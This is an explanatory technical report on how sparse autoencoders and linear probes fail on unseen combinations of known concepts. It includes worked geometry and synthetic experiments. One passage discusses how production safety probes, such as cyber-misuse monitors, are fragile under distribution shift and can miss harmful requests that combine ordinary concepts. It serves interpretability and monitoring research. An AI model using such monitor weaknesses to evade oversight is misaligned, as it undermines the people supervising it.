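# How sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts

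## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and new combinations of concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal state of a larger network into parts a person can interpret. Each layer of the larger network, which may be a language model or an image model, turns its input into a vector of numbers called an activation. Single entries of that vector seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The SAE rewrites the vector as a short list of active features, chosen from thousands or more, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a language, a profession or a type of software bug.

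SAEs often have trouble when familiar concepts appear together for the first time, which should not happen if features really were the parts from which activations are built. An SAE's training text may contain plenty about Christmas and plenty about July but almost nothing about "Christmas in July", an example from Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the right answer is known, and found that they generally recover concepts poorly in combinations absent from their training.

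### Concepts as directions

Suppose that m concepts exist and that a vector z records how strongly each is present in an input, with a zero for every absent one. The activation y has d entries. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that the two are related by

y = Az

where A is a matrix with one column per concept. Each column is a direction in the space of activations, and a concept that is present adds its direction, scaled by its strength. A text about a happy cat yields the "cat" direction plus the "happy" direction, along with whatever else the text is about. For real networks the equality is approximate, and researchers usually allow a constant offset as well.

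The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly practical. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and pushing an activation along a chosen direction changes what a language model writes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) reviews this evidence. It also points to rival accounts in which some features are not single directions, so the equation is better treated as a working model than as an established fact.

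A language model presumably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. When m exceeds d, the network holds its concepts in *superposition*, and y = Az has more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many vectors z produce the same y. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because any one input involves at most k of the m concepts, where k is small, and few of the candidate vectors are that sparse. The set of concepts active in an input is its *support*, so a new combination of concepts is a new support.

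### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder maps the activation to a code h, a list of feature strengths that are mostly zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

h = σ(Ey + e)  
ŷ = Wh + w

E and W are learned matrices, e and w learned offsets. The columns of W, one direction per feature, form the dictionary. If training went perfectly, W would match A and h would match z, up to the order and scale of the features. In its basic form, training minimises

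‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖h‖₁

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute feature strengths, penalises codes with too much in them, and the constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The main variants differ in the function σ. A ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. A JumpReLU encoder keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. A Top-K encoder keeps only the K largest values, which directly fixes the number of active features.

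The loss has no term for concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that the encoder can learn any mapping that reconstructs the training activations with a low loss, including one that relies on which concepts happened to occur together in the training data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

### Linear encoding does not guarantee linear reading

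It is tempting to reason that if concepts enter the activation linearly, a linear rule must be able to get them out again. Garg and colleagues separate these two claims. Linear representation is the equation y = Az. Linear accessibility is a further condition: for each concept i there must be a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with y comes within a tolerance ε of the true strength zᵢ. Writing aⱼ for the direction of concept j, the probe's reading is

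⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all j other than i.

The second part is interference, the contribution of other concepts to the reading for concept i. Overlapping directions don't always cause interference. In the paper's example, the "cat" and "happy" directions overlap, yet both concepts can be read perfectly because each concept's probe is perpendicular to the other's direction. Two dimensions are enough to do this for two concepts. With more concepts than dimensions, no choice of probes removes all the interference, and the important question is how much of it can add up.

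Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, supplies the benchmark. Its classical theorem of 2006 states that for a suitable and known matrix A, every z with at most k active entries can be recovered exactly when the number of dimensions d is of the order of

k ln(m/k).

The recovery is nonlinear: among all vectors that would produce the observed y, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of the order of

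(k² / ln k) · ln(m/k)

and that k² ln m is enough. The dependence on the number of active concepts has gone from roughly k to roughly k².

The square comes from worst-case interference. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about √(ln m / d). In the worst case, all k active concepts shift a probe's reading the same way, so the interference is k times that amount, and keeping it below ε takes about k² ln m / ε² dimensions. The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement of directions and probes does much better. If d is too small, some probe must overlap appreciably with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing exactly those k concepts makes the reading wrong. The probe fails on that particular combination but may work well on nearly all other inputs.

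Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096, which is well above what nonlinear recovery needs but far too few for linear reading. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1. In their simulations, nonlinear recovery began to succeed at a constant of about 2, which would raise the 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

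An SAE encoder is not strictly linear, because it applies σ. But Garg and colleagues show that, for concepts that are simply on or off, the near-quadratic requirement still holds when the encoder adds an offset and applies a function that only ever rises with its input, as a ReLU encoder does. The result does not strictly cover Top-K, because its cut-off depends on the other features, although Vompa places all the standard one-step encoders in the linear regime.

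Vompa also notes that the quadratic requirement comes from demanding a guarantee for every possible support at once. For one fixed support and randomly drawn directions, the interfering terms differ in sign and partly cancel, so on the order of k ln m dimensions are enough with high probability. The constants are not small, however. For the million concepts with 100 active, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, assuming no noise, a tolerance of one half and a one per cent chance of failure. This bound is conservative, and the true requirement may be much lower.

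A more important assumption is that directions are random with respect to which concepts occur together. Vompa notes that in trained networks "Christmas" and "December" can lie in similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. Christmas in July gets no such help. The optimistic bound describes a typical combination and is least reassuring for unusual ones.

### Solving for a code, or predicting it

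The alternative to reading features off in one step is to search for the code that best explains each activation. Given a dictionary W, the standard formulation, known as the Lasso, is

minimise over h:  ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

These are the same two terms as in the SAE's loss, but here the unknown is the code for a single activation, whereas SAE training looks for one set of encoder weights for all activations. FISTA, a widely used algorithm for this problem, usually starts from a code of all zeros. In each round it computes the reconstruction error, adjusts every coefficient in the direction that reduces that error, then shrinks all coefficients towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. A momentum term speeds up convergence. The problem is convex, so the starting point does not affect how good the final solution is. FISTA takes more computation than an SAE encoder, which needs only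 a single pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 rounds as typical for FISTA.

*Per-sample inference* solves for each activation's code separately. An SAE uses *amortised inference*, in which training produces an encoder that can then compute the code for any later activation with very little computation. The encoder's code may be worse than the one a per-sample search would have found. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe the *amortisation gap* as the measure of this loss.

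The rounds matter because they keep activation attributed to one feature from also counting towards another. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5 and an input contains only the first concept, at strength 1, projecting the input onto the second direction gives 0.5, although the second concept is absent. A per-sample search can assign the whole activation to the first feature, leaving none for the second.

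A trained encoder can use a threshold to filter out interference between features, but the threshold reflects the combinations in its training data. Suppose the reading of a feature for concept C rises by 0.3 whenever concept A is present and by 0.3 whenever concept B is present. If A and B never occur together in training, a threshold of 0.4 prevents every false activation there. An input that contains both A and B but not C then produces a reading of 0.6, and the feature for C activates wrongly. Real encoders have many more ways to adapt, but this invented example shows how a rule can work on every combination seen in training and still fail on a new combination of familiar concepts.

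Per-sample inference avoids thresholds fitted to past combinations, but it still depends on training data because, outside synthetic experiments, the dictionary must be learned from data. For a given dictionary, codes are unique only if no two different k-sparse codes reconstruct the same activation. Recovering the dictionary is a separate problem, and it requires sufficiently varied data. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), if the data cover each combination of features, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both size and description length must, for some input, use at least twice as many features as the true one allows. Guarantees of this sort do not apply when a combination is missing from the training data.

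### New combinations, new concepts and new kinds of input

A *compositional shift* occurs when some supports in the test data never occur in the training data, but every concept in them occurs in some training support. For example, if training inputs pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, a test input that pairs concept 1 with concept 3 creates a compositional shift.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version for data with labelled attributes. It also requires that the way each combination of attributes produces inputs stays the same, so that only the frequency of the combinations may change. Its running example is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures that show waterbirds or landbirds against water or land backgrounds. Training covers three of the four combinations, and waterbirds on land appear only in the test.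 Earlier work with Waterbirds usually kept all four combinations in training and made some of them rare, which is a milder condition because a learner can use even a few examples to correct itself.

A system that has seen every part may still fail on new combinations of them. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), a model learned to produce images with two slots, each holding a small figure. The training images included every figure in each slot, but only alongside one base figure in the other slot. The model fitted those images almost perfectly but failed on test images that paired the figures freely.

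A new concept poses a different problem from a new combination of known ones. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) lists it separately as "unseen data shift", giving the example of the colour red appearing only in the test data. An SAE trained on data without a concept has had no chance to learn a direction for it, and a better way of computing codes cannot add one.

*Covariate shift* is any change in the kind of inputs while the rule for labelling them stays fixed, such as moving from English to French or from short prompts to long ones. A compositional shift with a stable labelling rule is a covariate shift, but not every covariate shift is compositional. French text may bring new concepts, new combinations and different strengths at once, so a drop in accuracy on it does not show which of these caused the drop.

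In synthetic data, the experimenter defines the concepts, so the distinction between a new combination of concepts and a new concept is sharp. In natural data, the distinction depends on what we count as a concept. For example, "Christmas in July" is a new combination if we count only Christmas and July as concepts, but a new concept if we count the retail promotion as one too.

### Where the combination is missing

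Classifying an input from its SAE features usually involves three trained components: the network, the SAE and a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the SAE's code. Each has its own training data, and a combination of concepts can be absent from any of these datasets. An experiment is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify which datasets lack the combination.

If the network's training data did not include the combination, the network may not represent it as the sum of its parts. The equation y = Az can then fail for that input before the SAE processes it, so the SAE is not the cause. If the network's training data included the combination but the SAE's did not, the problem is the one described on the previous pages. The activation may be a proper sum, but the SAE learned its encoder and dictionary from other sums.

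If a combination is missing only from the probe's training data, the probe may misclassify it even when the SAE's code is entirely correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a case where the label depends only on concept 1, but concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training. A classifier can then score well by giving weight to the feature for concept 2, but it goes wrong when concept 1 appears with concept 3. No improvement to the SAE is guaranteed to fix this, because relying on concept 2 never increased the probe's error on its labelled examples.

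In practice the three sets of data differ enormously in size, and the probe's is normally the smallest. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that labels the topic of each word fragment as a language model writes. They used Gemma 3 and its existing SAEs, and trained only the final detector, on 7,000 synthetic conversations. They sampled these conversations so that every ordered pair of their seven topics could occur. This is sensible engineering, but it means that their test scores do not measure how the monitor performs on pairs withheld from training.

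The gap matters for safety monitoring. Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that such probes take little compute but are fragile under distribution shifts, especially when they are trained on short prompts and then used on long inputs. Those probes take raw activations as input, and the shift from short to long is not purely compositional. Mallagundla and Patel cite a production system at Rakuten that uses SAE features to detect personal data, but also studies in which SAE features gave no consistent advantage over raw activations.

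Kramár and colleagues observe that harmful cyber requests closely resemble common, legitimate defensive ones. A request may therefore be dangerous because of how it combines concepts that are each ordinary, and the people who assemble a monitor's training set cannot list every such combination in advance.

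## A worked example: three concepts in a two-dimensional activation

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work through an example of the smallest compositional shift, which needs only three concepts. They put these concepts into an activation with two entries, so the example also has superposition but can still be solved by hand. The example contains no neural network, and activations equal Az exactly for every pair of concepts, including the pair missing from the training data. A failure on that pair must therefore come from the probe or the SAE.

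Each input contains two of the three concepts, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training inputs contain concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. Test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3. The label is positive when z₁, the strength of concept 1, exceeds 0.5. The paper calls this a safety-relevant threshold, so a missed positive represents a dangerous input that passes as safe.

The paper sets A₁ = (2, 0), gives A₂ and A₃ length 1, and leaves their angles open. A convenient choice is to place them 120 degrees to either side of A₁:

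A₁ = (2, 0)  
A₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)  
A₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To illustrate the paper's example, this report adds the 120-degree angles, the individual inputs below and the calculations that use them. The general accuracy formula and the experiments come from the paper.

The three directions divide the plane into three wedges. Training activations lie in the wedges between A₁ and A₂ and between A₂ and A₃. Every test activation lies in the third wedge, between A₁ and A₃, which contains no training activations.

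### Why a perfect linear rule misses half the positives

Take the linear probe first, with no SAE involved. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two entries of the activation. When concepts 1 and 2 are present, y₁ = 2z₁ − z₂/2 and y₂ = (√3/2)z₂. The second entry reveals z₂, which makes it possible to remove concept 2's contribution from the first entry. The result is a linear reading of concept 1:

r(y) = y₁/2 + y₂/(2√3)

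Substituting the three directions shows what r measures for any input:

r(y) = z₁ − z₃/2

The rule "positive if r exceeds 0.5" classifies every training example correctly. On the first training pair, z₃ is zero, so r equals z₁. On the second, z₁ is zero and r is never positive, so the rule correctly gives a negative. No other linear rule avoids all training errors, because the boundary has to follow the line z₁ = 0.5 across the first wedge, which determines the rest of it.

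On the new pair, the same rule becomes

z₁ > 0.5 + z₃/2.

The stronger concept 3 is, the stronger concept 1 must be before the rule detects it. At a given z₃, the rule misses inputs with z₁ between 0.5 and 0.5 + z₃/2, a strip of width z₃/2. The average width over z₃ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, so the rule is wrong on a quarter of the test inputs (75% accuracy). All the errors are missed positives, because concept 3 can only raise the threshold. Since half the test inputs are positive, the rule misses half of the positives.

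The rule fails on the new pair because concept 3 interferes with the reading. The probe vector behind r is perpendicular to A₂, so concept 2 does not affect the reading, but the probe's inner product with A₃ is −1/2. In two dimensions, a probe cannot be perpendicular to both A₂ and A₃ unless they lie on one line. With a third dimension, one probe could be perpendicular to both, and the rule would carry over to the new pair.

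These errors come from the association between concepts 1 and 3. In training, concept 3 appears only when concept 1 is absent, so counting concept 3 as evidence against concept 1 does not increase training error. The shortcut through concept 2 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn of does not explain the errors. Concept 2 is present in every training input, so its presence gives no information about the label, and r does not depend on it.

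A probe trained on the true concept strengths would have more rules to choose from. Concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in training, so the rule z₁ − wz₃ > 0.5 fits the training labels perfectly for any w of at least −0.5. Setting w to 0 gives the correct rule, which also works on the new pair. A linear probe on activations can't learn this rule because the geometry forces w to be 1/2. Recovering the right code makes the correct rule available, but other values of w still fit the training labels equally well.

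### The formula for other angles

Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for general angles by comparing areas in the activation plane. Let φ be the angle between A₁ and A₂, and θ the angle between A₁ and A₃. Both angles are below 180 degrees, and their sum must exceed 180 degrees so that the three wedges don't overlap. The positive test inputs fill a parallelogram of area α = sin θ, and the negative ones fill another of the same area.

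If the probe's boundary cuts off a triangle of correctly detected positives next to A₁, the accuracy is

1/2 + α₁/(2α), with α₁ = sin φ sin θ / (2 sin(φ + θ − 180°)).

If the missed positives form the triangle instead, the accuracy is

1 − α₂/(2α), with α₂ = sin θ sin(φ + θ − 180°) / (2 sin φ).

At 120 degrees, α is 0.866 and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.433, so both formulas give 75%, which matches the direct calculation. The formulas agree because the boundary passes through the corner where z₁ and z₃ both equal 1.

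Both cases become easier to read in terms of a single number, the amount c by which each unit of z₃ raises the threshold for z₁:

c = sin(φ + θ − 180°) / (2 sin φ)

The accuracy is 1 − c/2 when c is at most 1/2, and 1/2 + 1/(8c) when it is larger. This also shows that the paper's condition for choosing between the two formulas has its inequality reversed. The paper assigns the first formula to angles with φ + θ/2 below 180 degrees. For φ = 90° and θ = 120°, that would give an accuracy of 100%, but c is 1/4 and the correct accuracy is 87.5%. The error doesn't affect the 120-degree case.

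The 75% accuracy depends heavily on the angles. Accuracy on the new pair is about 91% if both angles are 100 degrees and about 64% if both are 150 degrees. The paper's simulations agree with its predictions across a range of angles. The example therefore shows that a probe with no training errors can fail on a new pair, and it shows the direction of the errors, but the 75% is not an estimate of accuracy in a real model.

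The paper repeats the exercise with labels based on concepts 2 and 3. Like concept 1, concept 3 is paired only with concept 2 in training, but the effect is much stronger with the 120-degree directions. A₁ is twice as long as A₃, so the rule for concept 3 becomes z₃ > 0.5 + 2z₁ on the new pair, and its accuracy falls to about 56%.

Concept 2 is hard to detect with a linear probe even before the shift. It occurs with both other concepts in training, and each pairing needs a different boundary. A linear rule that is perfect when concept 2 occurs with concept 1 is only 62.5% accurate when it occurs with concept 3. The probe for concept 2 also did poorly on the training combinations in the paper's simulations. A linear probe for concept 1 looks perfect in training only because concept 1 occurs with just one other concept there.

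### Reading one activation with an encoder and with a solver

An SAE encoder is not linear, so it might be expected to escape the problem. Consider the input z = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is positive because 0.6 exceeds 0.5. Its activation is

y = 0.6A₁ + 0.8A₃ ≈ (0.8, −0.69).

In a basic SAE, each feature has one ReLU unit. The unit that reads z₁ perfectly in training outputs max(0, r). For this activation r = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.2, and a probe that thresholds this feature at 0.5 gives a false negative. ReLU only removes negative values, so it cannot restore the 0.4 that concept 3 subtracts.

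The unit that recovers z₃ perfectly in training does worse on the new pair. It computes z₃ − 2z₁ = −0.4, so it outputs zero. Each of the two concepts suppresses the other's feature. This suppression was useful in training because it kept each feature inactive when the other concept was present.

Per-sample inference begins with the activation and asks which concepts could have produced it. Suppose the solver knows the true directions and may use at most two concepts. It can try each pair in turn:

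| Pair | Strengths that reproduce y exactly | Sum of absolute strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | z₁ = 0.2, z₂ = −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | z₂ = −1.2, z₃ = −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 3 | z₁ = 0.6, z₃ = 0.8 | 1.4 |

If strengths cannot be negative, only the last row remains, and the solver recovers 0.6 and 0.8. It can do this without earlier examples in which concepts 1 and 3 occurred together.

The ban on negative strengths is essential here because any two of the three directions span the whole plane, so without it every pair can reproduce every activation. A solver that minimised the sum of absolute strengths without a sign restriction would choose the first row and make the same error as the ReLU unit, with z₁ again at 0.2. *Methods*, a page of notes on the algorithms in the paper, gives the FISTA objective without a sign restriction and mentions non-negativity only for a separate baseline.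 For three non-overlapping wedges in a plane, an objective without that restriction cannot recover all three pairs, whatever the angles. The paper's figure shows sparse coding recovering all three concepts up to scale, so the method behind it presumably kept the codes non-negative.

The usual guarantee for sparse recovery doesn't cover this example either. It relies on the *restricted isometry property*, which requires the matrix to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. To distinguish any two codes with k active entries, the property must hold for vectors with up to 2k active entries. Here k is 2, so it must hold for up to four, but it fails at three because the matrix maps (1, 2, 2) to zero. Larger synthetic problems can satisfy the property without relying on the signs of the code's entries.

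### Too small an encoder, and no training signal

According to Mencattini and colleagues, the amortisation gap closes completely only if the encoder is flexible enough to compute the best sparse code for every activation and has learned to do so in training. The basic SAE in this example meets neither condition, and the two failures need different fixes.

The lack of expressive power shows up in the formula for z₁. The reading r is correct when concept 1 occurs with concept 2. When it occurs with concept 3, the correct reading is the mirror image, r′(y) = y₁/2 − y₂/(2√3). For every permitted pair, the true strength is the largest of r, r′ and zero:

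z₁ = max(0, y₁/2 + |y₂|/(2√3))

For the activation above, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is correct. The absolute value puts a bend in the function that a single ReLU unit can't reproduce, because the unit has only one slope wherever it is active. It can use r or r′ but not both. Adding the pair (1, 3) to the training data would not help, because the unit could only fit a compromise between the two readings.

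*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes the same point about SAEs in general. It tests them on toy models, real model activations and large natural datasets, and finds that they fail to recover concepts when their design ignores *nonlinear separability*, which occurs when no straight boundary separates the activations that contain a concept from those that don't. This limitation applies even without a compositional shift. An SAE with one unit per concept and the three true directions already fails on concept 2 in training, where that concept has two partners.

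The paper's basic comparison therefore does not show why the SAE's codes fail to recover the flat planes on which the true pairs lie. A weak encoder could cause this failure even if the training data were complete.

Testing a more powerful encoder can distinguish between the two explanations. One hidden layer with four ReLU units is enough to compute the formula for z₁, since two units can produce |y₂| and two more can pass y₁ on with its sign. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The larger SAE recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it still got the new pair wrong, mapping its activations onto the familiar pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 3).

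The better explanation for that result is that the training loss contains no term for the wedge between A₁ and A₃; lack of capacity cannot explain it. Two encoders that agree on the other two wedges have the same loss, even if one is right about the new pair and the other is badly wrong. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the optimiser. More examples of the familiar pairs would not distinguish them, because those examples all fall in the same two wedges.

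If a continuous encoder, such as a ReLU encoder, maps new activations onto familiar pairs, it can give a mixture of concepts 1 and 3 a code that contains neither concept. Suppose that an input changes smoothly from mostly concept 1 to mostly concept 3, with feature 1 active at the start and feature 3 active at the end. If the two features are never active together, there must be a point in between where both are inactive, because the code changes continuously.

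The test covers one kind of encoder on one small problem, so it does not rule out an architecture that extrapolates correctly. For example, an encoder built to imitate the steps of a sparse solver might do better on the empty wedge than one with a general-purpose hidden layer. The hand calculations also assume the true directions are known, whereas a trained SAE has to learn them. Finding out whether its encoder or its dictionary causes more of the error requires experiments that replace one component at a time.

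### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong code

SAEs return a reconstruction along with each code, and a large reconstruction error can sometimes reveal a new combination. If the decoder holds the true directions, the basic SAE's code for the example activation is (0.2, 0, 0), which rebuilds (0.4, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.69). The error has length 0.8, compared with about 1.06 for the activation. A more flexible encoder confined to the familiar pairs can do only slightly better. Its best non-negative code is (0.4, 0, 0), with an error of 0.69. Both errors are large enough that anyone monitoring them would notice the failure.

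Other wrong codes leave no error at all. The three directions satisfy

A₁ + 2A₂ + 2A₃ = 0,

so adding any multiple of (1, 2, 2) to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Adding 0.1 times that vector to (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives (0.7, 0.2, 1.0). Both codes produce exactly the same activation, but the second includes concept 2, which is absent from the input, and overstates the other two.

The label stays the same in that case because 0.6 and 0.7 are both above the threshold of 0.5, but it can change in others. For example, the input (0.45, 0, 0.6) is negative, but the code (0.55, 0.2, 0.8) reconstructs its activation perfectly and puts concept 1 above the threshold. A probe that applied the correct rule to this code would wrongly label the input positive, and checking the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

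The sparsity penalty distinguishes between such codes. The strengths in (0.6, 0, 0.8) add up to 1.4 and those in (0.7, 0.2, 1.0) to 1.9, so a per-sample solver restricted to non-negative codes would choose the first over the second. But the penalty affects an SAE encoder only during training, which never includes the new pair, so nothing ensures that the trained encoder will give that pair the code with the smaller sum.

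Counting active features would also reveal the error here, because every true input has two concepts and the wrong code has three active features. A Top-K encoder with K set to 2 could not produce this code. In a real network, the number of concepts in an input is unknown and presumably varies, so one extra active feature would go unnoticed.

Exact matches between different codes are rarer in high dimensions. If the feature directions are in general position in d dimensions, two different codes can produce the same activation only if they involve at least d + 1 features between them. The minimum is three features in two dimensions and 4,097 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. But real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so a wrong code can go unnoticed without matching exactly. Their dictionaries are also learned, and a feature that merges two concepts can help reconstruct an activation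 from the wrong features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that if the codes are wrong, any explanation based on them is wrong too, no matter how accurately they reconstruct the activation. Checking the codes directly requires the true concept strengths, which are known only for synthetic data.

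## Withholding combinations in synthetic data with thousands of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also withheld combinations in much larger synthetic problems, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. These problems again contain no neural network, so the combinations are missing only from the data used to train the SAE and the probe.

### Building the data and the split

The data generator fills A with normally distributed random numbers, which gives each concept a random direction. For each input, it picks k concepts, usually 10, gives each a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes y = Az. The usual training set has 5,000 inputs, and each SAE has as many features as there are concepts.

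In most of the experiments the number of activation dimensions follows the compressed-sensing formula with its constant set to 2:

d = 2k ln(m/k)

With 10 active concepts, 100 concepts get 47 dimensions and 10,000 concepts get 139. Superposition therefore grows from about two concepts per dimension to about 72.

The split depends on concept 1. With 100 concepts it looks like this:

| Data | Concept 1 | Other active concepts come from |
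|---|---|---|
| Training and in-distribution (ID) test | present | 2 to 50 |
| Training and in-distribution (ID) test | absent | 2 to 100 |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) test | present | 51 to 100 |

No input combines concept 1 with concepts from both halves, such as 20 and 70. The label is positive when z₁ exceeds 0.5, as in the three-concept example.

Concepts 51 to 100 occur in training, but never with concept 1, so the shift is strictly compositional. The code's documentation, *Data Generation*, describes the second row differently, with inputs that lack concept 1 also drawing only on the first half of the list. Half of the concepts would then never occur in training, and the OOD test would test new concepts. The results support the paper's description. At 100 concepts, 90% of the directions in the Top-K SAE's dictionary were close to true ones, which would be very unlikely if half the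 concepts had never appeared.

The split also reverses the association between concept 1 and the second-half concepts. With 10 active concepts, more than 99.8% of the training inputs without concept 1 contain at least one second-half concept, while no training input with concept 1 contains any. In training, a second-half concept therefore reliably indicates that concept 1 is absent. In the OOD test, every input contains concept 1 together with nine second-half concepts. This is the same problem as in the three-concept example, but with nine misleading concepts instead of one.

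### The methods under comparison

The *oracle* runs FISTA with the true matrix A as its dictionary, so only its probe is trained on data that lacks the withheld combinations. *DL-FISTA* learns its dictionary by alternating between solving for codes with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The SAEs come in ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K versions. The linear probe uses raw activations.

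Comparing DL-FISTA with the oracle shows how much performance is lost by learning the dictionary. Differences between an SAE and DL-FISTA are harder to attribute to a single cause, because the two methods compute codes and learn directions differently.

### What each measure isolates

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how well codes match true concept strengths. It is the average correlation between paired features and concepts across the test inputs, with the one-to-one pairing chosen to make the total correlation as high as possible. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

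Probe accuracy is a less demanding measure. A logistic classifier is trained on each method's codes to predict the label, and it can combine any number of features. A code can therefore give good accuracy even if no single feature represents concept 1.

A stricter measure is the AUC of a single feature, the probability that the feature is stronger on a random positive input than on a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues pick the feature with the best AUC on ID data and report its score on both tests. This favours the linear probe, whose "features" are the outputs of a regression trained on the true concept strengths. One of those outputs is trained to predict concept 1, whereas the SAEs and DL-FISTA don't use the true strengths.

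Cosine similarity also compares each of the SAE's dictionary directions with its matched true direction, without using test inputs. Support precision is the share of active features that correspond to concepts present in the input, and support recall is the share of present concepts whose features are active.

Cosine similarity needs a baseline, because the matching step raises the score of even a random dictionary. Among 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions, the closest one to a given concept typically has a cosine of about 0.3. The paper reports values of 0.2 to 0.35 for problems of that size, which is about as good as chance.

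MCC alone cannot locate a fault, as a small invented example shows. Take two concepts, P and Q, each present half the time and independently of the other, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose that an SAE's codes mix them:

h₁ = P + 0.75Q  
h₂ = Q + 0.75P

Each feature correlates with its own concept at 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8, so the MCC is 0.8. These codes could come from an SAE with the true directions in its dictionary but a faulty encoder. In that case, the cosine similarity is 1, and a per-sample solver using the dictionary would recover P and Q. The codes could also come from an SAE with a wrong dictionary, whose directions are proportional to (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1). That dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.8 but reconstructs every activation perfectly from the mixed codes, and a solver using it would return the same codes, apart from a little shrinkage. The MCC is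 the same in both cases, but a better encoder helps only in the first.

Support precision also distinguishes between two kinds of SAE that can have the same MCC. One activates the wrong ten features, while the other activates all hundred and leaves the information in their relative strengths.

### Results of the sweeps

In problems with 50, 100 and 200 concepts, of which 3, 5 or 10 were active, the oracle's MCC rises sharply to nearly 1 once the number of activation dimensions passes the threshold that compressed sensing predicts. DL-FISTA follows the same curve but needs somewhat more dimensions. The SAEs also improve with more dimensions but level off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5, even where the oracle is nearly perfect.

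The sweep over problem size raised the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, with 10 concepts active and 5,000 training inputs throughout. The table gives the main results, one of which, DL-FISTA's MCC at 100 concepts, comes from the sweep over training data.

| Method | MCC on the ID test | Probe accuracy on the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | at least 0.95 at every size | about 0.97 |
| DL-FISTA | about 0.98 at 100 concepts, about 0.3 at 10,000 | 0.92 at up to 500 concepts, below the linear probe at the largest sizes |
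| SAEs | 0.2 to 0.5 | no consistent advantage over raw activations |
| Linear probe | below 0.1 at 10,000 concepts | 0.83 at up to 500 concepts |

The oracle's probe reaches 97% accuracy even though its training data never combines concept 1 with a second-half concept. When the codes are right, gaps in the probe's own training data therefore cause few errors here.

More training data helped DL-FISTA but hardly helped the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to about 0.98 with 1,000. The Top-K and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45 in a sweep that went up to 100,000 inputs. The JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1, which looks more like a training problem than a limit on what such an encoder can do. On the OOD test, DL-FISTA's accuracy was 0.88 and the linear probe's was 0.68, and every SAE scored lower than the probe.

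The sparsity sweep used 1,000 concepts and varied how many were active at once. As more concepts became active, the oracle's single-feature AUC on the OOD test stayed near 1, the linear probe's fell from 0.97 to 0.88, and those of the SAEs and DL-FISTA approached 0.5. The paper says per-sample methods "degrade gracefully" in this sweep, which describes the oracle much better than DL-FISTA. DL-FISTA had higher accuracy than the linear probe only when 10 or fewer concepts were active.

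### Why the linear probe does so badly on one measure and well on another

At 10,000 concepts, the linear probe's MCC is only 0.07, but its AUC for the label is about 0.93. In *Compositional Sparse OOD*, the overview page for the code, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite the low MCC as evidence that linear probes "degrade sharply" in OOD generalisation. This reading is questionable because the MCC is already low on familiar combinations.

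A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, explains much of the contrast. Suppose all m concepts vary independently and equally. The best linear readout from d dimensions then explains, on average, d/m of a concept's variance, so the average correlation cannot exceed √(d/m). This ceiling is 0.69 for 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and 0.12 for 10,000 concepts in 139 dimensions, where no linear rule can recover most concepts accurately.

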